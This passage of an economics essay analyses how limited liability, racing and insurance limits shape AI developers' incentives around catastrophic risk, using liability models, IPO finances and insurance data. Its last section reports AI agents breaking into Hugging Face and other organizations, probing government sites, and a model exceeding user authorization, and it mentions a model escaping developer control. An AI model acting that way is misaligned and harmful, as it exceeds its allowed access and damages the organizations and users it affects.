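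It also makes the cause harder to identify. A company that is short of cash may cut safety spending because it can't afford it, even if it would have to pay for any accident in full. A rich judgment-proof company would cut it because its owners keep the savings while someone else bears the losses. Only the second reason applies to an AI developer that has plenty of money but sells a product that could cause more harm than the developer could pay for.

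### What carries over to AI

The large oil producers in Texas orphaned few wells, even before the state required bonds from everyone. They could afford to plug their wells, and they would have had to pay if they had refused. A large AI developer is in the same position only for harms it could pay for. In a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would be more like one of the small operators.

The comparison with AI is still imperfect, because every oil well eventually needs plugging. A small operator who planned to walk away was avoiding an almost certain cost, whereas an AI developer deciding whether to spend money on safety faces an accident that will probably never happen. The Texas study is good evidence that firms avoid bills they expect to receive, but weaker evidence of how they treat a 1% chance of ruin. None of the studies covers anything close to a trillion-dollar accident, so only theory supports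 the prediction that owners become indifferent to the size of a catastrophe.

Wells and toxic waste are also easier to monitor than the risks of AI products. Texas could count its abandoned wells, and an insurer could examine an operator's record before setting a premium. Polluting plants had to report their emissions every year. These harms happened often enough for economists to detect a change within a few years, and most of the damage stayed near the site. An insurer or regulator would have much less evidence for judging whether an AI developer that had never caused a catastrophe had been careful or lucky. An AI accident could also affect people in many countries at once.

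The findings about corporate structure probably apply better to AI, since they depend less on the type of harm. Manufacturers seem to have left hazardous work to small firms, oil companies sell aging wells to buyers who can't afford to plug them, and parent companies invested less in precautions at subsidiaries once they no longer had to pay the subsidiaries' debts. An AI developer could use a thinly funded subsidiary, or license its model to a small company that deals with the public, though the developer might still be liable for its own part in building the model. *Bestfoods* had a stronger effect on pollution at subsidiaries of publicly traded companies, so there is little reason to assume that large, well-known companies would avoid such arrangements.

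The restraint that lenders imposed on Gilje's oil companies may not carry over to AI developers. A developer that raises most of its money by selling shares has no bank watching its financial ratios. A bank that did lend to it would probably worry less about a small chance of catastrophe than an oil company's bank would about a string of dry wells, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on the victims.

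## Economic models built for AI developers

None of the field studies covers an AI developer, so economists have begun to model one. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) include limited liability in their model. They have since revised the paper several times, changing both the model and their advice to regulators.

The model has one developer, many identical households and two periods, which represent the short run and the long run. In the early versions, the developer first chooses how novel to make its product. A more novel product is more useful, but its harms are harder to predict. The developer then either releases the product to everyone or tests it on a small group. In the second period, it uses what it has learned to decide whether to sell the product or withdraw it.

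Some of the product's harm falls on users, who expect it and pay less as a result. The rest falls on everyone, including people who never bought the product. The developer is the only seller and charges as much as users will pay, so its revenue equals their whole benefit from the product. It ignores the harm that falls on everyone, except for the share it suffers itself as a member of the public.

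Suppose a developer sells licenses at price p, and each license sold does harm h to the developer and to each of N other people. The developer wants to sell if p is greater than E[h], its own expected harm. Society gains only if p is greater than (N + 1) · E[h], the total expected harm.

### Charging before release or after the harm

A regulator could close this gap with a Pigouvian tax, which charges the developer for the harm it does to others. The regulator can charge for the actual harm after it happens, much as a court does under strict liability, or for the expected harm before release. In the September 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues show that either charge leads to the best outcome if the developer can always pay and agrees with the regulator about the risk.

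They then assume that the developer never pays more in a period than its revenue in that period. An after-the-fact charge now fails. For each license, the developer pays N · h or p, whichever is smaller, so its expected gain from selling is larger than society's by

E[max(N · h − p, 0)]

This is the average shortfall from the theory of risk-shifting, with the product's revenue in place of the firm's net worth.

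Suppose a product would earn $6 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so releasing it would cost society $4 billion on average. But if the regulator can charge the developer only after the harm occurs, and only up to its revenue, the developer has a 99% chance of keeping its $6 billion and a 1% chance of keeping nothing. It expects to make $5.94 billion, so it releases the product. Even if the regulator could also take the owners' $100 billion stake, the developer would still expect to make $4.94 billion.

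If the regulator charges the expected harm of $10 billion before release, a developer worth $100 billion can pay, although it could never pay $1 trillion. It will not release the product, which earns only $6 billion. If the product earned $15 billion, the developer would pay the fee and release it, and society would gain $5 billion on average. The developer makes the right choice in both cases because it must pay a fee it can afford to release the product, rather than face a small chance of damages it could never pay.

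A developer may also be unable to afford the advance fee. In the model, a fee larger than the product's revenue would take everything the product earned, so the developer would have no reason to sell it. Selling it would also be bad for society, since its expected harm is greater than its benefit. Capping the fee at the product's revenue therefore doesn't distort the decision to release. This result is slightly fragile, because a developer that neither gains nor loses money might still release the product to win market share or collect data. A regulator could prevent that by forbidding release until the developer has paid the full fee.

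The fee would also have to depend on the developer's precautions, which the model leaves out. In the earlier example, $3 billion of testing and delay cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%. If this also cut the fee from $10 billion to $2 billion, the developer would spend $3 billion to save $8 billion in fees, so it would take the precaution. A flat $10 billion fee would give it no new reason to be careful.

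Advance fees are politically difficult because developers would often pay large sums for harm that never happened. With a 1% risk of harm, that would be the case 99 times out of 100. Guerreiro and colleagues mention this problem as a difficulty for enforcement.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

A charge imposed after harm occurs deters a developer only as much as the developer expects to pay it. Suppose a developer could pay $1 trillion in full and would earn $6 billion from releasing a product. The regulator puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1%, so it expects $10 billion of harm. The developer puts the chance at 0.1%, so it expects to pay only $1 billion and releases the product. If developers are too optimistic, giving them more to lose would solve only part of the problem.

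With an advance fee the regulator's estimate decides the amount, so the developer can't lower it by being optimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues nevertheless consider these fees impractical, because the ideal fee depends partly on what the developer believes. For each license it is

N · Eₛ[h] + (Eₛ[h] − E_d[h])

where Eₛ is the regulator's expectation and E_d the developer's. The first term is the expected harm to the public. The second corrects for a developer that underestimates the harm it will suffer itself. Regulators can't observe E_d, and a developer could lower its fee by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is.

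This objection to charging for release is weak, because the correction concerns only one person's share of the harm. With a population of 340 million, a developer that thought its product perfectly safe would owe about $30 on top of a $10 billion fee. If it pretended to expect a hundred times as much harm as the regulator did, it would save about $3,000. The regulator could also leave the correction out.

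Disagreement between the developer and the regulator does more harm earlier, when the developer chooses what to build and how to test it. An optimistic developer overvalues a test because it expects a good result. Suppose the product will be worth $20 billion if it passes a test. A developer that puts the chance of passing at 90% values the test at $18 billion, while a regulator that puts it at 50% values the test at $10 billion. In the latest version of the model, larger tests are more likely to reveal something. If that likelihood rises with the square root of the number of people tested, this developer will want to test the product on more than three times as many people as the regulator would, and those people and everyone around them will bear the risk.

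All versions that allow for disagreement treat each side's beliefs as fixed, and the later ones assume that developers are the optimists. The Berlin experiments suggest that the cap on losses may cause some of this optimism, in which case limited liability would do more harm than the model implies. The model also uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome, so if the developer were right about the risk, a policy that is ideal in the model would hold back useful products.

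### From liability to approval

The table shows how the recommendation changed.

| Version | What the developer chooses | What a test reveals | Recommended policy | Best outcome reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Novelty, testing, release | All of the harm | Mandatory testing and capped liability | Yes, if the product is risky enough to need a test |
| September 2024 | Novelty, testing, release | Part of the harm | Testing and approval by a regulator | No, products are too novel |
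| March 2025 and May 2026 | Testing, release | Part of the harm, more reliably in a larger test | Two-stage approval | Yes |

In the December 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that even a tiny test reveals exactly how much harm the product will do. Capped liability is then enough to prevent a harmful release, because the developer knows the harm before deciding whether to release the product. If the harm would be greater than the product's revenue, liability would take all of that revenue, so the developer withdraws the product. If the harm would be smaller, the developer can pay for it in full.

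They also found that approval without liability was not enough, because a developer that paid nothing for the harm done by approved products would make them too novel. Adding liability corrected this, and developers would then not need permission to release a product once they had tested it. The main drawback was a delay for products that were safe enough to release at once. The economists thought this delay small because a test lasts only a fraction of a product's life.

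How well this would work for a rare catastrophe depends on what a 1% risk means. If one product in a hundred has a dangerous flaw that a test would expose, mandatory testing and capped liability would be a good solution. But if every product carries a 1% chance of an accident that depends on how people happen to use it, a test would probably find nothing, and the developer would face the same gamble as before.

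The September 2024 version is closer to the second case, because some uncertainty remains after a test. An after-the-fact charge limited to revenue fails again. Guerreiro and colleagues now recommend that a regulator decide both whether the developer must test the product and whether it may release it, which they compare to drug approval. The regulator makes the right decision about any product it receives, but developers still make products that are too novel because they bear so little of the harm.

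The regulator could not credibly promise to reject every product that lacked the ideal level of novelty, although such a promise would solve this problem in theory. Once a developer had spent the money and built a useful product, the regulator would do better to test it and perhaps approve it than to ban it, and the developer would know this.

By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had concluded that testing and approval could achieve the best outcome after all. In the first stage, the regulator either allows a full release or limits the product to a test group of a certain size. In the second, it uses the results to allow or forbid wider release. The policy is much the same as in 2024 but looks better mainly because the model is narrower. The developer now starts with a finished algorithm and no longer chooses how novel to make it. The new result doesn't resolve the earlier concern that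 approval leaves developers free to build products that are too risky.

In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues keep this policy and compare it with a tax on each license sold. They find that approval is better, but only at the testing stage, because a single tax rate can't give every developer the right test size when some are more optimistic than others. After testing, the best tax is either zero or the product's entire revenue, which has the same effect as approving or banning it.

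This version moves limited liability to an appendix, and its main model assumes that developers can pay whatever they owe. In the appendix, liability is again limited to one period's revenue, and after-the-fact charges again fail. Advance charges still lead to the right decision about full release, but no longer to the right test. Suppose a test would earn $20 million and do $100 million of expected harm. The developer pays only $20 million, so testing costs it less than it costs society, and it enrolls too many people. The 2024 version did not have this problem because a test on almost nobody was enough.

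This failure depends on the assumption that a developer can pay only from the test's own sales. A developer with $100 billion could pay the other $80 million. Approval avoids the problem even when the developer can't pay, because it limits the size of the test directly instead of charging the developer. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that limited liability strengthens the case for acting before release, through approval, advance charges or mandatory insurance.

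The model leaves out some problems with approval. A regulator must be able to judge the tests, and the 2024 version cites a count of 71 large AI models built by companies on their own and only two by governments. The economists also warn that large firms might influence the regulator in their favor.

Tests may also be a dangerous way to learn about catastrophes. In the model, harm is proportional to the number of users, so a test on 1% of the population does 1% of the harm. This may be reasonable for an AI product that spreads false information. But if a single copy could escape its developer's control, a small test might be almost as dangerous as a full release. In that case, the model's formula for products that can't be withdrawn would be a better guide. Under that formula, the regulator allows a release only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and there is no testing stage.

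In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to its Claude Mythos model, in a program called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this as the kind of testing their model predicts. The match is loose, because an unregulated developer in the model holds a product back only if the harm to itself is greater than what customers will pay. A real company seems more likely to do so out of concern for its reputation or for other people.

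Other economists have asked whether to wait or to learn by using AI. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarize this work, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about the risk of disaster as time passes, whether or not they use the technology, which favors delay. Gans (2024) assumes that people learn by using the technology, which can favor faster adoption if they can stop later.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not slow a race

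A developer may also ignore the size of a catastrophe because it expects a rival to cause one anyway. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this as a race between two competitors to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Tan focuses mostly on countries such as the United States and China but also discusses companies.

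The competitors are identical and care only about average outcomes. Each decides whether to deploy first, at a cost of I, or to let the other do so. The system is worth V and is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader gets the rest. If it isn't, each of them suffers damage D. Their expected payoffs are

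Leader: (1 − S) · π · V − (1 − π) · D − I

Follower: S · π · V − (1 − π) · D

The expected damage, (1 − π) · D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a competitor compares leading with following. It prefers to lead once V is above

I / ((1 − 2S) · π)

and D does not appear in this threshold. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose deployment costs $50 billion, the winner takes everything (S = 0), and the system has a 1% chance of being unsafe. The table shows how valuable the system must be in three cases.

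| Damage to each competitor | To make leading better than following | For the leader to break even | For both together to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $50.5bn | $51.5bn | $52.5bn |
| $1tn | $50.5bn | $60.6bn | $70.7bn |
| $10tn | $50.5bn | $151.5bn | $252.5bn |

If a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in damage and the system is worth $100 billion, both competitors would be better off if neither deployed it. Each still races, because it would lose less money as the leader than as the follower. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets larger.

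Unlike the owners of a judgment-proof firm, the leader in Tan's model bears its own damage in full, but it expects to suffer the same damage if it waits. More wealth would make a judgment-proof firm more careful but have no effect on the leader.

The result depends on the assumption that if one competitor waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. Waiting might instead give the rival time to make its system safer. If this cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the threshold would rise to $55.6 billion for a $1 trillion catastrophe and about $101 billion for a $10 trillion one, so it would again depend on the size of the catastrophe. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which the competitors choose whether to race. Both can hold back if the cost of a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first.

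The effect can also reverse if each competitor believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. Tan gives examples of AI executives who have justified their work in this way. If a developer thinks its own risk is 1% and its rival's is 2%, and a catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion, leading reduces its expected loss by $10 billion. The threshold falls from $50.5 billion to $40.4 billion. If the catastrophe would cost it $10 trillion, the developer would deploy first even if the system were worth nothing, so the people most worried about AI could have the strongest incentive to rush.

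Tan also argues that a smaller disaster would not work as a warning, because it would not shrink the winner's prize. That follows if people learn only how bad a catastrophe could be. If they also learned that one was more likely, the threshold would rise a little, because an unsafe system earns nothing. It would rise much more if they concluded that waiting made everyone safer.

As evidence for the model, Tan notes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the danger. This is weak support, because the competitors may not have believed the warnings or may have expected profits large enough to justify the risk.

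### Money posted before deployment

A cost that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out. Tan therefore proposes that whoever deploys AGI should first place money in an account it can't touch, or issue a catastrophe bond, which pays out after a defined event. The leader would get the money back only if the deployment was safe. If the leader posts an amount P and the winner takes everything, the threshold becomes

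(I + (1 − π) · P) / π

The deposit P must be twice the damage D to make the leader as cautious as both competitors together would want. With damage of $1 trillion to each, that is $2 trillion. Tan accepts that no company or country could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller sum would still help. In this formula, a deposit of $100 billion would raise the threshold only from $50.5 billion to $51.5 billion, far below the $70.7 billion that would be best for both.

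Ordinary liability would have the same small effect as the deposit. If a court could take the leader's $100 billion stake after a catastrophe, but not the follower's, the leader would face an extra 1% chance of losing $100 billion. Racing and truncation can therefore make each other worse. The race removes the leader's reason to worry about damage that both competitors would suffer, and truncation limits the penalty a court can impose to replace that incentive.

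Tan's text, however, describes a stricter rule than the formula. Tan writes that the leader should forfeit the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because the forfeit would then be certain, the leader would weigh the full amount instead of 1% of it. The amount needed falls from $2 trillion to $20 billion, which is the expected damage to both competitors together. A company worth $100 billion could post that. The rule works for the same reason as the advance fee in the first model, but it would require someone who could certify that a system was safe.

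Tan also proposes sharing the prize. In the example, promising the follower about 14% of the system's value would raise the threshold to $70.7 billion without anyone having to post money. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the share would need to be 40%. The required share never exceeds half, because equal shares would leave no reward for going first.

The result also depends heavily on the race being winner-takes-all. Several companies already sell competing AI models, and a developer that comes second may still earn a lot. If the second-place developer could expect 40% of the value without any agreement, the threshold in the example would already be about $250 billion. Tan assumes AGI would be different because the first to have it would dominate everyone else.

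### Caps without bankruptcy

Neither model includes bankruptcy. Tan's competitors can suffer any amount of damage, and they have no creditors or limited liability. Guerreiro and colleagues do limit what the developer pays, but they describe the limit in their 2026 appendix as a cash-flow constraint. The developer has no savings for the regulator to take, and it doesn't lose its second-period revenue if a disaster happens in the first, so it has nothing at stake beyond the current sales of one product.

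This assumption overstates how reckless a rich developer would be about a medium-sized accident. If a product that earned $6 billion did $50 billion of harm, the developer in the model would pay only $6 billion, although a developer with $100 billion could pay in full. The assumption matters less for a $1 trillion catastrophe, because $100 billion would also be far too little.

The model also can't show how a developer would behave as it ran short of money, or whether the prospect of large future profits would make the developer more careful. Either could change the decision to release a dangerous product. On limited liability, Guerreiro and colleagues refer readers to Tirole (2010), who shows that it changes the best design of Pigouvian taxes and can justify rules beyond after-the-fact liability. They also cite Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2026) as a study of liability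 design under catastrophic risk.

The two models aren't calibrated to data either. The 2024 version includes one numerical example, in which the ideal product is about 18 times as novel as the one the developer would choose, because society would test it before releasing it. The economists picked the numbers to show that this could happen. Tan marks the current race inside the suicide region on a graph, as an illustration rather than an estimate. Placing a real developer there would require knowing the chance of a catastrophe, which experts disagree widely about, and what the runner-up would earn.

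## What AI developers' finances, insurance and conduct show

Anthropic's owners now have much more at stake than the $100 billion of the AI developer in the earlier examples. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and US law required it to publish its accounts and a list of risks beforehand. From these figures, we can estimate that an accident would currently have to cost more than about $1.7 trillion before bankruptcy limited the owners' losses, although victims of much smaller accidents would have trouble collecting in full.

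### What the owners could lose

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) puts the company's value at about $2 trillion when trading opened the next day at $111.50. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97, which implies a value of about $1.7 trillion. The owners' stake therefore lost about a quarter of a trillion dollars in value within hours, although no accident had occurred.

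OpenAI is still private and publishes much less. Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a $1.4 trillion valuation, up from $852 billion in March. The higher figure was an asking price, not the price of a completed sale.

Stakes this large change the result of the earlier calculation, in which a $3 billion precaution that cut the risk of a $1 trillion accident from 1% to 0.2% was worthwhile only for owners with more than $375 billion at stake. Anthropic's owners have over four times that, so they would gain by paying for the precaution. If the accident left the company unable to pay, they would lose all $1.7 trillion, which is more than the $1 trillion of harm.

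A worse catastrophe would still cost more than Anthropic could pay. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Roughly half of this was lost output, and the rest was the value they put on deaths, lasting illness and poor mental health. If an AI accident could do that much harm, cutting its probability from 1% to 0.2% would be worth $128 billion to society but less than $14 billion to Anthropic's owners, so the owners would refuse to spend $20 billion on it.

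The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor choosing between them therefore has no financial reason to consider that outcome, and we shouldn't expect the share price to reflect it.

Anthropic's owners could also lose much of their stake because of an accident at another company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. This shared risk gives each developer a reason to want its rivals to be careful. But if the owners think a rival will probably cause a disaster anyway, they have less to gain from their own precautions, as in the race models.

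### What the victims could collect

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Its only reported debt was $6.2 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The share offering then brought the company about $79.4 billion, and The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) also reports a private investment of $26 billion. The cash, short-term investments and new funding total about $237 billion, before fees and any spending since September.

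This is an unusually large amount for creditors to collect from, but it is only about 14% of the company's market value. Most of the rest reflects the profits investors expect in the future. Anthropic's models would be worth little to creditors if a government banned their use after a catastrophe. Its staff could leave, and Trout points out that California, where many AI researchers work, does not enforce contracts that stop them from joining a competitor.

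Victims would also have to share the money with Anthropic's suppliers. By early November, the company had signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About half is due by the end of 2030. The company may also have to pay $150–175 billion under agreements with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

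Anthropic could cancel some of these contracts. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, note that from 2027 it can end a lease with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. Others last much longer, such as a $110 billion deal with Amazon that runs until 2036. Where Anthropic can't cancel, it must pay whether or not it uses the computers.

The company owes most of the money under these commitments only as suppliers provide the computing, so the commitments are not yet debts. But if the company goes bankrupt and abandons a contract, the supplier can claim damages, usually as an unsecured creditor alongside accident victims. The supplier generally has to subtract from its claim what it could earn by renting the computers to someone else.

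Suppose Anthropic had $237 billion to divide and its victims had claims of $1 trillion. If the victims were the only creditors, they would get about 24 cents on the dollar. If suppliers also had valid claims for $450 billion, about half of the commitments, each creditor would get about 16 cents on the dollar, and the victims' total would fall from $237 billion to $163 billion. A catastrophe that scared customers away from AI would also leave suppliers with computers nobody wanted to rent, which would make their claims larger.

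Some of Anthropic's owners would be among those creditors. Amazon and Google both hold shares in the company and sell it computing power. In a bankruptcy they would probably lose their shares, but they could still claim any money owed to them as suppliers.

The $237 billion may not last long either. The commitments due by the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic can meet these commitments if it keeps growing quickly. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes the company's warning that many of its costs are fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default. A developer in that position might be tempted to gamble for resurrection even if no catastrophe had happened.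 Anthropic is far from that position now, since it still has most of the money it has raised.

### Independent developers and conglomerates

Alphabet and Meta also build advanced AI, but most of their revenue comes from advertising. Trout, using figures from mid-2025, found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and market values in the low trillions. Anthropic's market value is now in the same range, but its owners depend much more on a single technology.

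Whether an AI developer is part of a conglomerate matters most for accidents of medium size. If an accident did $500 billion of harm, Anthropic could pay in full only if investors were still willing to fund it. Alphabet might be able to pay over several years from its advertising profits, much as BP has paid for the Deepwater Horizon spill. A conglomerate is therefore less likely to be judgment-proof, unless it has confined its AI business to a subsidiary with little money of its own.

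If customers stopped trusting AI, an independent developer could lose nearly everything, even if no court ordered it to pay damages, while a conglomerate would lose only part of its business. The threat of liability may therefore matter more to a conglomerate than to an independent developer, which may worry more about losing future profits.

Conglomerates are also spending heavily enough to need outside money. The Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. Selling shares is better for potential victims than borrowing, because it adds to the company's assets without adding creditors who would compete with victims for them. But it helps victims less if the company spends the money on something that an AI disaster would make worthless.

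### How much insurance exists

Insurance could add to what victims collect, but very little is available. In a passage of its filing quoted by the National Law Review, Anthropic warns that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so this is not a forecast, but people who sell insurance describe the market similarly.

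The Financial Times reported in *Insurers balk at multibillion-dollar claims faced by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. A year later, Munich Re was offering a policy against errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Insurers who specialize in AI told the Journal that the largest developers might face liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

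The table compares these sums with a catastrophe as costly as COVID-19.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $16tn catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re policy for AI errors, 2026 limit | $50m | 0.0003% |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks, 2025 | up to $300m | 0.002% |
| Trout's estimate of the most cover any company can buy | $20bn | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's cash and investments after its share offering | about $237bn | 1.5% |
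| Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers | $1.1tn | 7% |
| Anthropic's market value | about $1.7tn | 11% |

The surplus in the table is the money insurers hold beyond what they expect to pay out. They need it for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure, so they could never commit all of it to covering AI losses.

Ordinary business insurance might cover some AI accidents, but it was not designed for catastrophes. Trout expects policies to exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which could account for many of the worst cases. The policies also cap what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue.

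Insurers are also starting to exclude AI from these policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to put it in every policy, so the number shows how widely insurers are preparing to withdraw cover, not how many customers have lost it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has objected that exclusions will lead to more disputes, and it plans to advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

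Much of this affects businesses that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. If an AI system injured patients at a hospital, for example, they might hope to collect from the hospital's insurer as well as from the developer. If the hospital's policy excluded harm caused by AI, they would depend more on what the hospital and the developer could pay themselves.

New policies written for AI could fill some of the gaps, but their wording varies. Some cover only a model the customer has declared to the insurer, and only while it is doing the job the customer described. Others exclude systems the customer can't explain, which is a serious limitation because Anthropic concedes that developers can't fully control what their models do.

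The theory predicts that a firm will not want to buy insurance against harm it could never pay for. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers want to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it. He has an interest in saying that demand is strong, but he may be right. Such demand would fit the theory, because a developer worth more than $1 trillion would have to pay an uninsured claim of a few billion dollars itself. To test the theory, we would need to know whether developers would buy cover against losses larger than their entire value.

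### Trout's $20 billion test

In the fullest study of whether AI developers are judgment-proof, Trout concludes that being judgment-proof is not their most important problem. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market, so his employer would benefit if more developers bought insurance. He states that the company did not fund the research. His conclusion surprised him and went against his earlier work, so it is less likely that he was simply arguing for his employer. But he still recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes, on other grounds.

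Trout asked whether each company could pay $20 billion, which he estimated was the most commercial insurance any company could obtain. He chose this figure because he did not want to guess how large an AI disaster might be. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars, and some companies hold several. If a developer couldn't pay $20 billion, private insurance might solve the problem.

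His figures came mostly from mid-2025, and several are now badly out of date.

| Company | Trout's view of a $20bn bill | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Could almost certainly pay | No reason to revise |
| OpenAI, valued at $300bn | Lacked the cash, but might raise it | Seeking money at a $1.4tn valuation |
| Anthropic, valued at about $60bn | Probably could not pay, but might raise the money | $132bn in cash and investments even before its share offering |
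| xAI, valued at $80bn | More likely to pay than other startups | Part of SpaceX, which raised $85.7bn in June |
| Imbue, Mistral, Cohere, Scale AI | Probably could not pay | Probably still the case for the smallest |

Anthropic now passes the test easily, and OpenAI probably does too, so the test supports Trout's conclusion more strongly than it did when he wrote.

His reasoning about xAI is weaker. He counted it as safer partly because its founder, Elon Musk, was worth about $374 billion. But limited liability protects Musk's personal wealth, so Musk would normally pay only if he chose to.

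The test's main limitation is that it measures what insurers could cover and leaves out how much harm AI could do. Trout's result is good evidence that ordinary insurance would add little to the largest developers' assets, but it does not show that their owners have enough to lose to discourage them from taking extreme risks.

Trout also thinks that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times. He infers that other forces must matter more. But the theory also predicts little change. In the earlier example, a developer with a $100 billion stake refuses the $3 billion precaution, and it would still refuse with another $80 billion at stake. It would be more revealing to ask how Altman and Musk would behave if they had to pay for all the harm their companies caused.

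### Competition and overconfidence

Trout thinks competition and overconfidence distort safety decisions more than judgment-proofness does. Developers are racing for a market that they and their investors expect to be enormous. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. Safety research costs money upfront, and rivals can benefit from the results without paying. An AI accident comparable to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so a careless developer would bear only part of that damage.

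He expects overconfidence to be common because the industry is young and its founders are optimists. There may also be a "winner's curse", in which the company that pushes furthest ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger or overestimates the reward.

Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks. He cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, or finished them only after releasing the model. OpenAI also disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. By contrast, Trout argues, companies work hard to stop their chatbots from inventing facts, because customers will pay for a more reliable product.

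This contrast is plausible, but it doesn't show that competition matters more than the cap on losses. A developer without rivals would also fix frequent faults whose damages it could pay before rare ones that would bankrupt it. Both the cap and competition would lead developers to neglect catastrophes. To separate their effects, we would have to compare developers that face similar competition but have very different amounts to lose.

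The Berlin experiments suggest that the cap may cause some overconfidence, so the two are also hard to separate. Trout's ranking is therefore a reasonable judgment rather than a measured result.

### Paused training and a shelved model

AI developers gave up time and probably revenue for safety in 2026, which we might not expect if their owners simply ignored catastrophes.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic found that its own models had breached three organizations during security tests. It stopped its external tests of hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*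 (2026).

OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. Later that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorized.

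A pause in training can cost an AI developer little compared with what the company is worth. The developer can still sell its existing models, so it loses only what it would have gained by having new ones sooner. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. Even if a four-week pause cost it four weeks of revenue, or $5.2 billion, that would be 0.3% of its owners' $1.7 trillion stake. The owners would gain on average if the pause cut the chance of losing the company by more than 0.3 percentage points. The value of keeping the company in business could therefore justify a pause even if the owners had no duty to pay damages and no concern for other people.

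Long delays are harder to explain this way. If holding back a product cost the owners $50 billion, they would need to believe the delay reduced the chance of ruin by about three percentage points for it to be worthwhile. Computing contracts make a long delay more expensive, because the developer has to pay for many of the computers even if it isn't using them.

Reputation may also have played a part. Customers don't want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Anthropic had a particular reason to look responsible to investors when it paused in August, because it had submitted a confidential draft of its share offering on June 1. But a desire to look responsible explains public announcements better than private decisions, and the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper report.

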